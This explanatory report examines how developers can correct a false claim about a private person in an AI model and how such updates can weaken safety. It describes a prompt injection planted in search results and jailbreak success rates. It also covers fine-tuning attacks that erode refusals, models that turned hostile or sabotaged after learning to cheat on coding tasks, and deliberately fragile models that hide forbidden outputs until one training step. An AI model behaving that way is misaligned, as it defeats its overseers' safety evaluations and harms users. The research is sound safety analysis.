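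Search also brings in text that the developer did not write and cannot trust. A page about Anna Berg could contain a hidden instruction for an AI assistant to forward the user's emails. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes permission to store a text from "activation authority", the text's right to influence what the system does. Researchers have built tests of whether outside content can become an active instruction in a system with tools, and whether a fabricated knowledge-base entry can steer the system's later plans. A safety evaluation run without search covers neither risk. It may also understate what the system can do, since a model that lacks some dangerous knowledge might be able to find it online. Correcting the error by adding search therefore calls for new safety tests, even though it changes no weights.

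### Editing a fact in the weights

Model editing calculates a change to a few weights that should alter one fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), one of the best-known methods.

The researchers first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states. They then added noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely, and restored one state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The most influential states were those just before the answer and those in the middle layers at the last part of the subject's name. There, the feed-forward modules, which process each position in the text separately, mattered much more than the attention modules,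 which move information between positions.

ROME treats a weight matrix in one of these modules as a kind of lookup table. A list of numbers called the key represents the subject. Multiplying the key by the matrix gives another list of numbers, the value, which carries information about the subject to later layers. An edit takes three steps:

1. Calculate the key *k* by averaging the module's activity over several short texts that end in the subject's name.
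2. Search for a value *v* that makes the model give the desired answer, while changing its general description of the subject as little as possible.
3. Replace the old matrix *W* with a new matrix *Ŵ* that turns *k* into *v*.

The formula for the new matrix is:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is a covariance matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that summarises the keys the layer usually receives. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The added term is called "rank one" because it is one column multiplied by one row. Multiplying Ŵ by *k* gives exactly *v*, as intended.

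### Why related facts move too

The same matrix also handles every other key. For another key *q*, the formula gives:

Ŵq = Wq + s(v − Wk), where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

So *q* receives a share *s* of the change that the developer wanted only for *k*. If C is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and *k* has length 1, then *s* is the dot product of the keys *q* and *k*.

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. In a value, the first number stands for "has a conviction" and the second for "has no conviction". Anna Berg's key is (1, 0), and the key of her namesake, who does have a conviction, is (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. Let W have the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), so that both women have the value (1, 0). To correct Anna Berg's record, the developer changes her value by (−1, 1) to (0, 1). The new matrix has the rows (0, 0.5)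 and (1, 0).

| Person | Key | Old value | New value | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100% |
| Her namesake | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) | 60% |
| An unrelated person | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0% |

The edit has moved the namesake's value by (−0.6, 0.6). If later layers use the larger number, the model will now deny her real conviction. The unrelated person's key is at right angles to Anna Berg's, so the edit does not change that person's value.

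A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so its keys have more room to stay apart, and its matrix C steers the change away from directions that the layer uses often. Meng and colleagues found that a single edit did little damage when they tested GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements to insert. ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model favoured the right answer in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edit. With ordinary fine-tuning, that figure fell to 40.4%.

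People who share a name are probably a harder case than these similar subjects. ROME calculates the key from the name, so two people called Anna Berg would have almost the same key unless the surrounding text distinguished them.

ROME edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model associates with Anna Berg does not change what it associates with the post office robbery, so a user who asks who committed the robbery could still get her name. An output block would stop that answer.

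### Editing under realistic conditions

Later tests were much less favourable. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that models had answered wrongly, inserted the right answers with six editing methods and then let the models answer normally. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the edits worked 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% under earlier studies' scoring rules. ROME's edits worked 58.5% of the time.

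The earlier rules hid many errors. Testers fed the model the correct words as it answered, so one mistake could not lead to another, and they cut off its output at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let edited models stop by themselves, one correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics but then kept repeating his name. Another gave the right date for April Fools' Day but then said that 1 April ends at noon on 2 April. A user would see these errors, so the realistic score is a better guide to whether an edit would satisfy a complainant.

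An edited model may give the correct answer even if the edit has not changed the underlying fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes tests with negated questions, where the newly inserted answer should not appear. Edited models still tended to produce it, which suggests that many edits create a shortcut from the subject to certain words, regardless of the question.

### Edits in other languages

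The share *s* also helps explain why a correction made in English may not work in Hindi. The developer wants the change to spread to the Hindi question because it concerns the same fact, but that question has its own key. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, measured this share in Llama-3.1-8B. It peaked at about 0.4 for German but stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. A larger share alone would not have been enough, because much of the change needed in the other language pointed in a different direction from the English change.

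They also tested AlphaEdit, a newer method that restricts edits to directions the model's existing knowledge uses little. After English edits on CounterFact, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but only 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. A developer could edit each language separately. *CLM-Bench* (2026), which uses facts collected in Chinese instead of translations, supports this to some extent. It found that edits in Chinese and English could be added together without interfering with each other, though its analysis covered one layer and one class of methods. But the developer would still have to find and test the false statement in every language it serves.

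### Thousands of edits in succession

Correction requests arrive one at a time, so a developer that relied on editing would have to edit the same model repeatedly. In Yang and colleagues' test, every method except one was almost unusable after 1,000 successive edits, with an average success rate of 9.3%. The exception, a form of fine-tuning, averaged 40.5%. The average score for preserving unrelated knowledge was 21.3%.

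Damage builds up because each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have disturbed. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out an upper limit on how large the edited matrix can become after *t* edits. The limit rises in proportion to *t* for methods that ignore earlier edits, and much more slowly, with the logarithm of *t*, for methods that try to protect them. Their own method keeps a running summary of all the edited keys and refers back to the original weights. Each step then gives the same matrix as making all the edits at once, and the limit does not grow with *t*. The exact guarantee applies to a single layer, or to several layers edited independently.

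The older methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model. With Liu and colleagues' method, a Qwen3-8B model still gave the new answer 91.3% of the time after 10,000 CounterFact edits, but only 49.0% of the time when the questions were reworded. On zsRE, another set of questions, the figure for reworded questions was 84.5%. The model's general knowledge score fell only slightly, from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. Its score for leaving unrelated CounterFact answers unchanged was just 8.8% after 10,000 edits and was already as low as 11.3% after 1,000, but this is hard to interpret without the unedited model's score on the same questions.

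Other recent methods have also kept working through thousands of edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) linked a model's general abilities to a few dominant directions in its weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Protecting those directions largely preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) also reaches 20,000 edits, by choosing different layers for different facts. *EngramEdit* (2026) confines edits to a separate memory component and kept over 96% of the model's average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. The method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) declined much sooner, with its overall score on a Llama model falling from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

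Editing is fast. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that preparing 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, took about 6.5 hours and applying them another 0.9 hours. Most weights stay unchanged, but this does not guarantee that earlier safety evaluations remain valid, because the edited layers still take part in every answer. The general tests that Liu and colleagues used cover sentiment, general knowledge, grammar and inference, so a good score on them is not evidence that the model still refuses dangerous requests.

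### Fine-tuning and forgetting

To fine-tune the model, the developer needs only to supply examples of acceptable answers about Anna Berg, not to work out where the model stores a fact. A small run may take only hours. The examples can cover many phrasings and languages, which should make the correction more robust than a single edit, but the error can return when a prompt is worded unlike any of them. OpenAI falls back on a blocklist, which suggests that fine-tuning does not always succeed.

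The main side effect is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages earlier learning. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, isolated one cause. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts that it already answered reliably and 8,000 that it never got right, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on those facts first reached 93%, as the model learned the question format, and then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When they left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, which shows that the loss came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

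When the model lost facts, it gave wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly, instead of just declining to answer. A developer that trains a model to stop making up one claim may therefore cause it to make up others.

To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model facts about invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After the model learned 10,000 facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on facts it already knew dropped by 10.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for the codes. After a million facts, the drops were 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for codes. The model learned just as many new facts in both cases, which is evidence against the idea that it ran out of capacity.

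Their explanation is based on the same dot product as the ROME example. A training step that teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer about Milan towards Greece:

push on a stored fact ≈ learning rate × answer term × (new key · stored key)

The answer term depends on how the countries' representations relate to each other. "Bergadena" has a key similar to those of real cities, so learning a fact about it strongly shifts the model's answer for Milan, whereas a random code has a less similar key and has little effect. Stored facts are most at risk when many new facts have keys similar to theirs and the model only narrowly favoured the right answer before the update. By this reasoning, corrections about people could mostly disturb what the model has learned about other people with similar names, though the experiment was about places.

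The damage is partly avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy, a technique called self-distillation. This cut the loss from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Training only the attention modules also protected old facts, but the model then learned only 1% of the new ones, so this technique is useless for inserting a correction. Mixing old material into the training data, another common remedy, only partly prevents the loss, according to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025).

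*Stick to What You Know* (2026) brings together studies that found that models make up more information after training on unfamiliar facts. The studies cover short answers, longer texts and instruction data. The paper also compares remedies that fit the training examples to what the model already knows. These remedies are hard to apply when correcting an error, because a correction teaches the model something it does not yet get right. When the error concerns a private person, training the model to say that it has no reliable information might be safer than teaching it a biography.

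A single careful correction probably causes much less forgetting than these experiments found. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with at most eight billion weights on thousands of facts, while update B might use a few dozen examples about one woman, so the size of these losses shouldn't be applied directly to it. Hundreds of corrections to the same model might cause more forgetting, particularly if the developer compares each new version only with the one just before it.

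Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that losing a capability does not necessarily make a model less safe, so developers need separate tests for capability and safety. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals as well as its knowledge, and self-distillation may protect its knowledge of capital cities without protecting its refusals.

### Retraining on corrected data

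In retraining, the developer removes or corrects documents in the training data and trains a new model on the result. This is the slowest and most expensive remedy, so a correction usually has to wait for the next planned model, as it does when OpenAI filters someone's details out of future training runs.

If a false document caused the error, removing every copy and translation should help with all phrasings and languages, but no document contained Anna Berg's conviction. A new model may be less likely to generate such false claims, or it may generate one about a different offence. The developer can find out only by testing it.

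Retraining may change every weight, so no earlier result about the model's behaviour applies to the retrained model without a new argument that it does. Correcting the error this way may add little testing if the correction goes into a model that the developer was already going to build and evaluate. It adds much more if a regulator orders retraining outside the developer's schedule.

### Learning continuously after release

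Continual learning would remove the wait for the next model. The developer would keep training the released model on new data, daily or even continuously, so that corrections reached the weights soon after they arrived. As with repeated editing and fine-tuning, each round can damage both the model's original knowledge and earlier corrections.

By late 2026, researchers had made clear progress on continual learning. The editing methods that still work after 10,000 or 20,000 changes are a narrow form of it, and self-distillation comes from the same field. Thede and colleagues' results suggest that repeated fine-tuning with merged weights can also handle large numbers of real changes. Google Research's *The sleep framework* proposes another way for language models to retain knowledge during such training. Hernández-Lobato proposes a separate network that turns corrections given during a conversation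 into temporary changes to the model's weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model edits its own weights and repairs a damaged copy of itself. But the published editing tests mostly insert short facts into small open models, so success in them doesn't show that a large commercial model could learn from millions of users for months and remain safe.

Released products still seem to rely mainly on fixed model versions. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues described the weights of deployed language models as typically fixed. Anthropic's rule is that each model ID belongs to one set of weights, which excludes continual learning under an unchanged ID. Google Cloud's continuous tuning is closer to continual learning, but it is a fine-tuning service for customers, not a public chatbot that learns from its conversations. Some other major product could still use continual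 learning, especially where a provider regularly moves an alias to new weights without explaining how it trained them.

Many systems learn without changing their weights, by saving notes, user preferences or successful procedures and rereading them later. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which experience from harmless tasks made AI agents less safe. A saved correction can have a similar effect if the system applies it too widely. For example, a system that saves a note to ignore one false police report about Anna Berg might start ignoring police reports in general. The developer would then need to evaluate the system again as its memory grew, even though its weights had not changed.

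### The methods compared

For Anna Berg, update A affects the evaluations least and can stop the known statement almost immediately. The advantage of update B is that the correction stays with the weights, even when other companies use the model without the developer's filters. Update C makes most sense as part of a release that was already due. The times below are rough estimates for making each change and don't include testing.

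| Method | Time needed | When the error can return | Evaluations disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output block (update A) | Hours | Unlisted spellings or languages; use without the filter | Few; the developer can replay stored answers |
| Changed instructions | Minutes to hours | The model does not follow the instruction | Tests that used the old system prompt |
| Retrieval | Minutes to days | The system skips the search or finds nothing useful | Tests without search, especially for hostile text and dangerous knowledge |
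| Model editing | Hours | Rewording, reversed questions, other languages, later edits | Potentially all, with similar facts most at risk |
| Fine-tuning (update B) | Hours to days | Phrasings or languages unlike the examples; later training | Potentially all, including refusals |
| Retraining (update C) | Weeks to months | The new model invents the statement again | All |
| Continual learning | Hours to days per round | Later rounds overwrite the correction | Potentially all, after every round |

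## What updates do to behaviour elsewhere in the model

Editing, fine-tuning and retraining can all, in principle, undermine earlier safety results. The third claim, that changing the model alters other behaviour, matters only if these side effects are fairly common, large enough to notice, and affect something that a safety evaluation measures. Some researchers look for side effects by comparing successive versions of commercial products, usually without knowing what the company altered. Others train small models themselves, so they know exactly what they altered but not whether a large product's behaviour would change in the same way.

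### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion survey questions in March but 22.1% in June.

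Language models pick their words partly at random, so some answers would differ even without an update. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of the survey questions changed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers differed between runs, as did 7.0% of the June version's, so chance explains only a small part of the change. Individual answers can also change much more than the average score. GPT-4's score on a US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

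Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed no loss of ability, though many readers had taken it as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, which produced the fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4% reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, without really checking for factors in either month.

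The revised study includes composites, and GPT-4 still does much worse in June than in March. The two studies may disagree because they used different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many of them were even or ended in 5, and the March version could spot those. The code test had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share that ran rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

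Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point is that capability differs from behaviour. On their account, a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, while the cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning mostly affects which of them it displays. This distinction is less clear now that developers teach much of a model's reasoning in later stages, but it helps explain why a light fine-tune is more likely to invalidate findings about refusals, which are behaviour, than findings about missing abilities.

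Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 became more likely to refuse sensitive questions, while GPT-3.5 became less likely to. Chen and colleagues asked both models 100 sensitive questions that they were not supposed to answer. The share that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%. The researchers also tried a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. Its success rate fell from 78% to 31% on GPT-4, but only from 100% to 96% on GPT-3.5.

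### One API name, two months apart

Newer products can change just as abruptly. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT's models respond to people who seem to be losing touch with reality. A second AI model played a user who brought up, for example, a vaccine conspiracy or signs of mania over 20 turns of conversation. Graders scored helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

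In early October 2025, researchers tested the API name `gpt-5-chat-latest` and compared the results with mid-August results for the same name from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but by October helpful behaviour was ahead by a similar margin. The balance for the equivalent GPT-4o name was roughly the same both times, so a change in the test probably didn't cause the reversal. The comparison uses only 14 opening prompts and an AI grader, but a reversal that large is hard to attribute to noise. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had changed the weights, the instructions or something else.

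Kirgis and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if the product can change the next day. The model name they tested was an alias, and a developer that evaluated each snapshot before pointing the alias to it would have known about the reversal, even if nobody else did. The change was also an improvement, so anyone relying on the August result in October would have been too pessimistic. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT interface as through the API, which suggests that the setting can matter as much as the version.

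### Refusals after harmless training

Comparing products doesn't show what kind of training causes such changes. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) therefore fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat themselves, using Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and GPT-4 graded each answer for harm on a scale from 1 to 5.

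After one pass of training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama. In every case, the damage was greater for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so a developer that rechecked only one category could miss most of it. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse, but extra passes through the data did not always do so.

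Even a small training set can make a model unsafe. In a deliberate attack, Qi and colleagues trained models to put obedience first, using ten examples, none explicitly harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers then received the worst grade on up to 87.3% of the harmful instructions.

Harmless training might weaken refusals because any further training disturbs the weights, or because the model forgets earlier training as it learns new content. Fraser and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* by fine-tuning a model on its own answers to questions from the Dolly dataset instead of the dataset's answers. They repeated the training five times with different random starting points. Training on the model's own answers improved safety after one pass and eventually left it slightly below its starting level, while training on Dolly's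 answers lowered it much further. New content therefore seems to cause most of the loss, as it caused most of the forgetting when Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues taught a model new facts.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Weaker refusals are a fairly predictable side effect of updating a model. Betley and colleagues found a stranger one when they fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

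The effect depended on what the examples implied. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that it did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, so fine-tuning alone was not enough to cause it. Giordani argues that the harmful examples erode the model's existing safety training rather than teach it new motives.

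Some models seem to be more resistant than others. Kaplan, relying on a later summary by Dickson, notes that Qwen 2.5 models were relatively unaffected in the original study. Giordani, however, lists the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B among those affected most, so the resistance evidently did not extend to the whole family. It also did not hold for every topic, since Nghiem and colleagues later made a small Qwen 2.5 model misaligned with bad medical advice. Dickson found a small effect in nine open models, which gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 0.07% before. The rate doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format.

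MacDiarmid and colleagues obtained a related result without supplying any bad examples. A model that learned to cheat on its coding tasks during training also became misaligned on six other evaluations, some of which tested for sabotage. The researchers then gave the model more safety training with chat-style prompts. Its answers in chat tests looked fine again, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. A developer that tried to repair an update this way and reran only its chat tests would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

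### Drift that reasoning hides

Kaplan's experiment, cited earlier to show that a safety result can depend on whether a model reasons before answering, mainly tested how much harmful training it takes to change a model. Besides Qwen3.5-9B, it covered Llama 3.1 8B, an open model without a reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned both on the same 6,000 medical questions but varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan compared each model with a copy trained only on correct answers, so that further training alone could not explain a difference, and used repeated runs of the same model to measure the noise.

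The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers. An answer was acceptable if it declined resources or autonomy the task did not need.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
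| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the training seemed to have little effect on Qwen until 90% of the answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, although the drop at 25% was within the noise. Training on risky financial advice had a similar effect on Llama, lowering its score by 41 points compared with training on prudent advice. For Qwen with reasoning on, the drop was only 6 points, and it was no longer distinguishable from noise once Kaplan excluded answers based on a misunderstanding of the question.

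Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. In a separate run, the version trained on 75% harmful answers scored 21 points worse than the comparison copy when answering without reasoning, but only about 5 points worse after 256 tokens of reasoning (a few paragraphs at most). Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to hide some of the change, though this result is less certain.

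Kaplan suggests three explanations, any of which could be partly right. First, the training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Second, reasoning may restore some of the effect of the original safety training. Third, every version scores close to the maximum when it reasons, which leaves less room for the scores to differ, though this can't account for a gap of 30 points. The model doesn't appear to have been concealing bad intentions, because fewer than 2% of its replies combined unacceptable reasoning with an acceptable answer.

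Fine-tuning on correct advice had much milder effects. It did not increase either model's tendency to seek resources or autonomy, but it did weaken refusals. Compared with the unmodified models, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower, and Qwen's was 31 points lower with reasoning off. With reasoning on, Qwen's was 9 points lower, which is within the noise. Kaplan tested only 35 harmful requests and had not planned these comparisons in advance, but the results agree with what Qi and colleagues found in older models.

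Kaplan also used published software to measure how far the models' internal activity had moved in directions associated with traits such as power-seeking. In Qwen, this measure rose steadily with the harmful share of the training data, even while the reasoned answers stayed the same. But training on correct advice moved the measure about twice as far as adding harmful content then did. A large internal change therefore doesn't prove that a model's behaviour has become worse.

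An overall safety score can also hide the problem. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, acceptable answers about resources and autonomy fell by about 18 points after fully harmful training, while the average across all seven traits barely changed.

Kaplan also ran a test relevant to corrections that leave the weights alone, putting 100 harmful medical exchanges into the conversation as if the unmodified Qwen had given those answers itself. Qwen gave no harmful answers to the medical questions that followed, and its answers about resources and autonomy did not get worse. But it left 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered because it used up its allowance while still reasoning. At least in this model, bad text in the prompt affected its values less than the same kind of text in training, but still changed how it performed.

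All the tests were in chat form, and most training mixtures were used in only one training run. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning can cause hidden changes, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary updates cause them.

### Identical answers, different reactions to training

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that developers can't rule out these problems by testing the old version's answers, however many questions they ask and even if the update is small.

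The theorem concerns a list of forbidden pairs, each a question and an answer that the model must not give to it. A model is aligned if it never produces a forbidden pair. It is *robustly* aligned for a given set of training examples if it still produces none after a single training step on them, whatever the size of the step. The theorem states that, under mild technical conditions, an aligned model need not be robustly aligned, and no test based only on questions and answers can tell the two kinds of model apart. This holds for any list of forbidden pairs and any set of training examples.

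The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same answers. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input *x* by one matrix, W₁, and then by another, W₂. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ gives the output W₂A⁻¹AW₁x, which equals the original output, W₂W₁x, for every input. But training adjusts each matrix by an amount that depends on the other, so after the next training step the original and altered models can produce very different outputs.

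A model with two weights is enough to show this. Its output is the input multiplied by both weights. Model 1 has the weights 1 and 1, and Model 2 has 10 and 0.1, so both return every input unchanged. Suppose a training example has an input of 1 and a target output of 0.8, so both models' outputs are too high by 0.2. With a step size of 0.5, training subtracts 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 times the *other* weight from each weight.

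| | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Model 2 | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 9.99 and −0.9 | −8.99 |

Model 1 has moved almost exactly to the target, while Model 2 has far overshot it. No question asked before the update could have revealed this difference. In a large network, A contains many numbers, and Bakman and colleagues show that someone can choose them so that one harmless training step makes the model give a particular forbidden answer. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way may grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

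They also built language models that passed standard tests for privacy, resistance to jailbreaks and honesty, but failed after a single step of training on harmless data. They made these models fragile on purpose, so the experiments show that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Robust alignment is also a demanding standard, because it must hold for training steps of any size, and developers normally take small steps.

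The theorem rules out only inferring the new version's safety from the old version's answers. A developer can still test the new version directly or examine the weights for signs of fragility. The theorem matters most to a company that fine-tunes a model from a supplier it has little reason to trust. For a developer updating its own model, accidental damage of the kind Qi and colleagues measured seems a more realistic concern.

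### Updates that preserved or improved safety

Changing a model doesn't always make it less safe. GPT-4 became harder to jailbreak between March and June 2023, and the behaviour of `gpt-5-chat-latest` improved in autumn 2025. Chen and colleagues also cite ChatLog, which tracked ChatGPT over time and found that its scores on some common benchmarks mostly shifted by less than 5%. Developers often update models specifically to make them safer, but they can misjudge the effect, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering.

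Developers can also try to protect refusals during fine-tuning, most simply by mixing examples of refused requests into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of answers with the worst grade fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. That was still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 examples worked no better.

Newer methods address the cause of lost refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) traces the loss to shifts in the internal patterns that produce refusals, and limits those shifts during training. Jailbreaks then succeeded about as often against the fine-tuned model as against the original, and the fine-tuned model remained competitive at its new task. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the relevant pattern from the original model into the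 weights of a model that has already lost refusals. This repair also changes the weights, so the developer would have to test the repaired version too.

Researchers usually test a protective method on one round of fine-tuning. Gong and colleagues list several more such methods but regard it as an open question whether the protection would survive a long series of different updates. They also caution that a study that finds harm after one round of training does not by itself show that harm builds up over many rounds. A developer that handles correction requests every week would need to know both whether protection lasts and whether harm builds up.

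### Correcting a single fact

Most of these experiments used thousands of training examples, and several deliberately used harmful ones. Correcting a fact takes far fewer examples, and those examples are true. It is hard to find studies that correct one false statement about a person and then rerun a full set of safety evaluations.

The closest study is probably *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* by Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), which examines whether making a model more truthful makes it less safe. They identified a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that corresponds to making things up, then pushed that activity the opposite way with increasing strength. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and safety with two collections of harmful requests.

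| Strength of the push | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Successful attacks, AdvBench | Successful attacks, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Weak pushes did little harm but barely improved accuracy. At strength 3, accuracy rose by about six points and refusals began to collapse. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to an overlap between the attention heads (the units of the attention modules) involved in making things up and those involved in refusing. When they interfered with the 20 heads that overlapped most, attacks succeeded much more often. Two established methods for making models more truthful also increased successful attacks on the same model. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a fine-tuning method that keeps the two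 functions separate, and report that it preserved refusals.

Part of the conflict may come from the definition of truthfulness used, which includes not withholding harmless information. On that definition, a model that declines to discuss a sensitive subject is less truthful than one that answers, so it is not surprising that making a model more truthful in general also weakens its refusals. Correcting what a model produces about Anna Berg does not require that general change, so the result is a better guide to the effects of a broad campaign against false statements than to those of update B.

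The evidence suggests that the main concern with update B is weaker refusals. Accurate training material didn't make Kaplan's models seek more power, and secure code didn't make Betley and colleagues' models hostile, so a few dozen true statements about one woman are unlikely to do either. But refusals weakened after harmless training in both Kaplan's study and Qi and colleagues'. Fraser and colleagues also found that training on content new to the model was damaging, and a correction is by definition new to the model. Update B would probably weaken refusals much less than the training in those studies did, because it is so much shorter, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

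The wording of the correction could also matter. Alpaca and Dolly pair requests with answers that fulfil them, so they may teach a model to comply. If the developer instead trains the model on a reply it wrote itself, stating that it has no reliable information about Anna Berg, the training stays close to what the model already does, and Fraser and colleagues' results suggest that this weakens its refusals less. The more likely side effect would then be that the model starts to claim ignorance about other people, including public figures whose records it has learned accurately.

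## Deciding whether the law requires a new assessment

A fine-tune that corrects one false statement could weaken a model's refusals, but that possibility alone does not create a legal duty to retest them. The duty depends on what people use the system for, how capable the model is and where the developer offers it. A developer with customers in the EU would first check whether its system is high-risk, because the AI Act's most detailed definition of a change that requires a new assessment applies to high-risk systems. It would then check the EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and then the laws of California, New York and China.

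### The two triggers for high-risk systems

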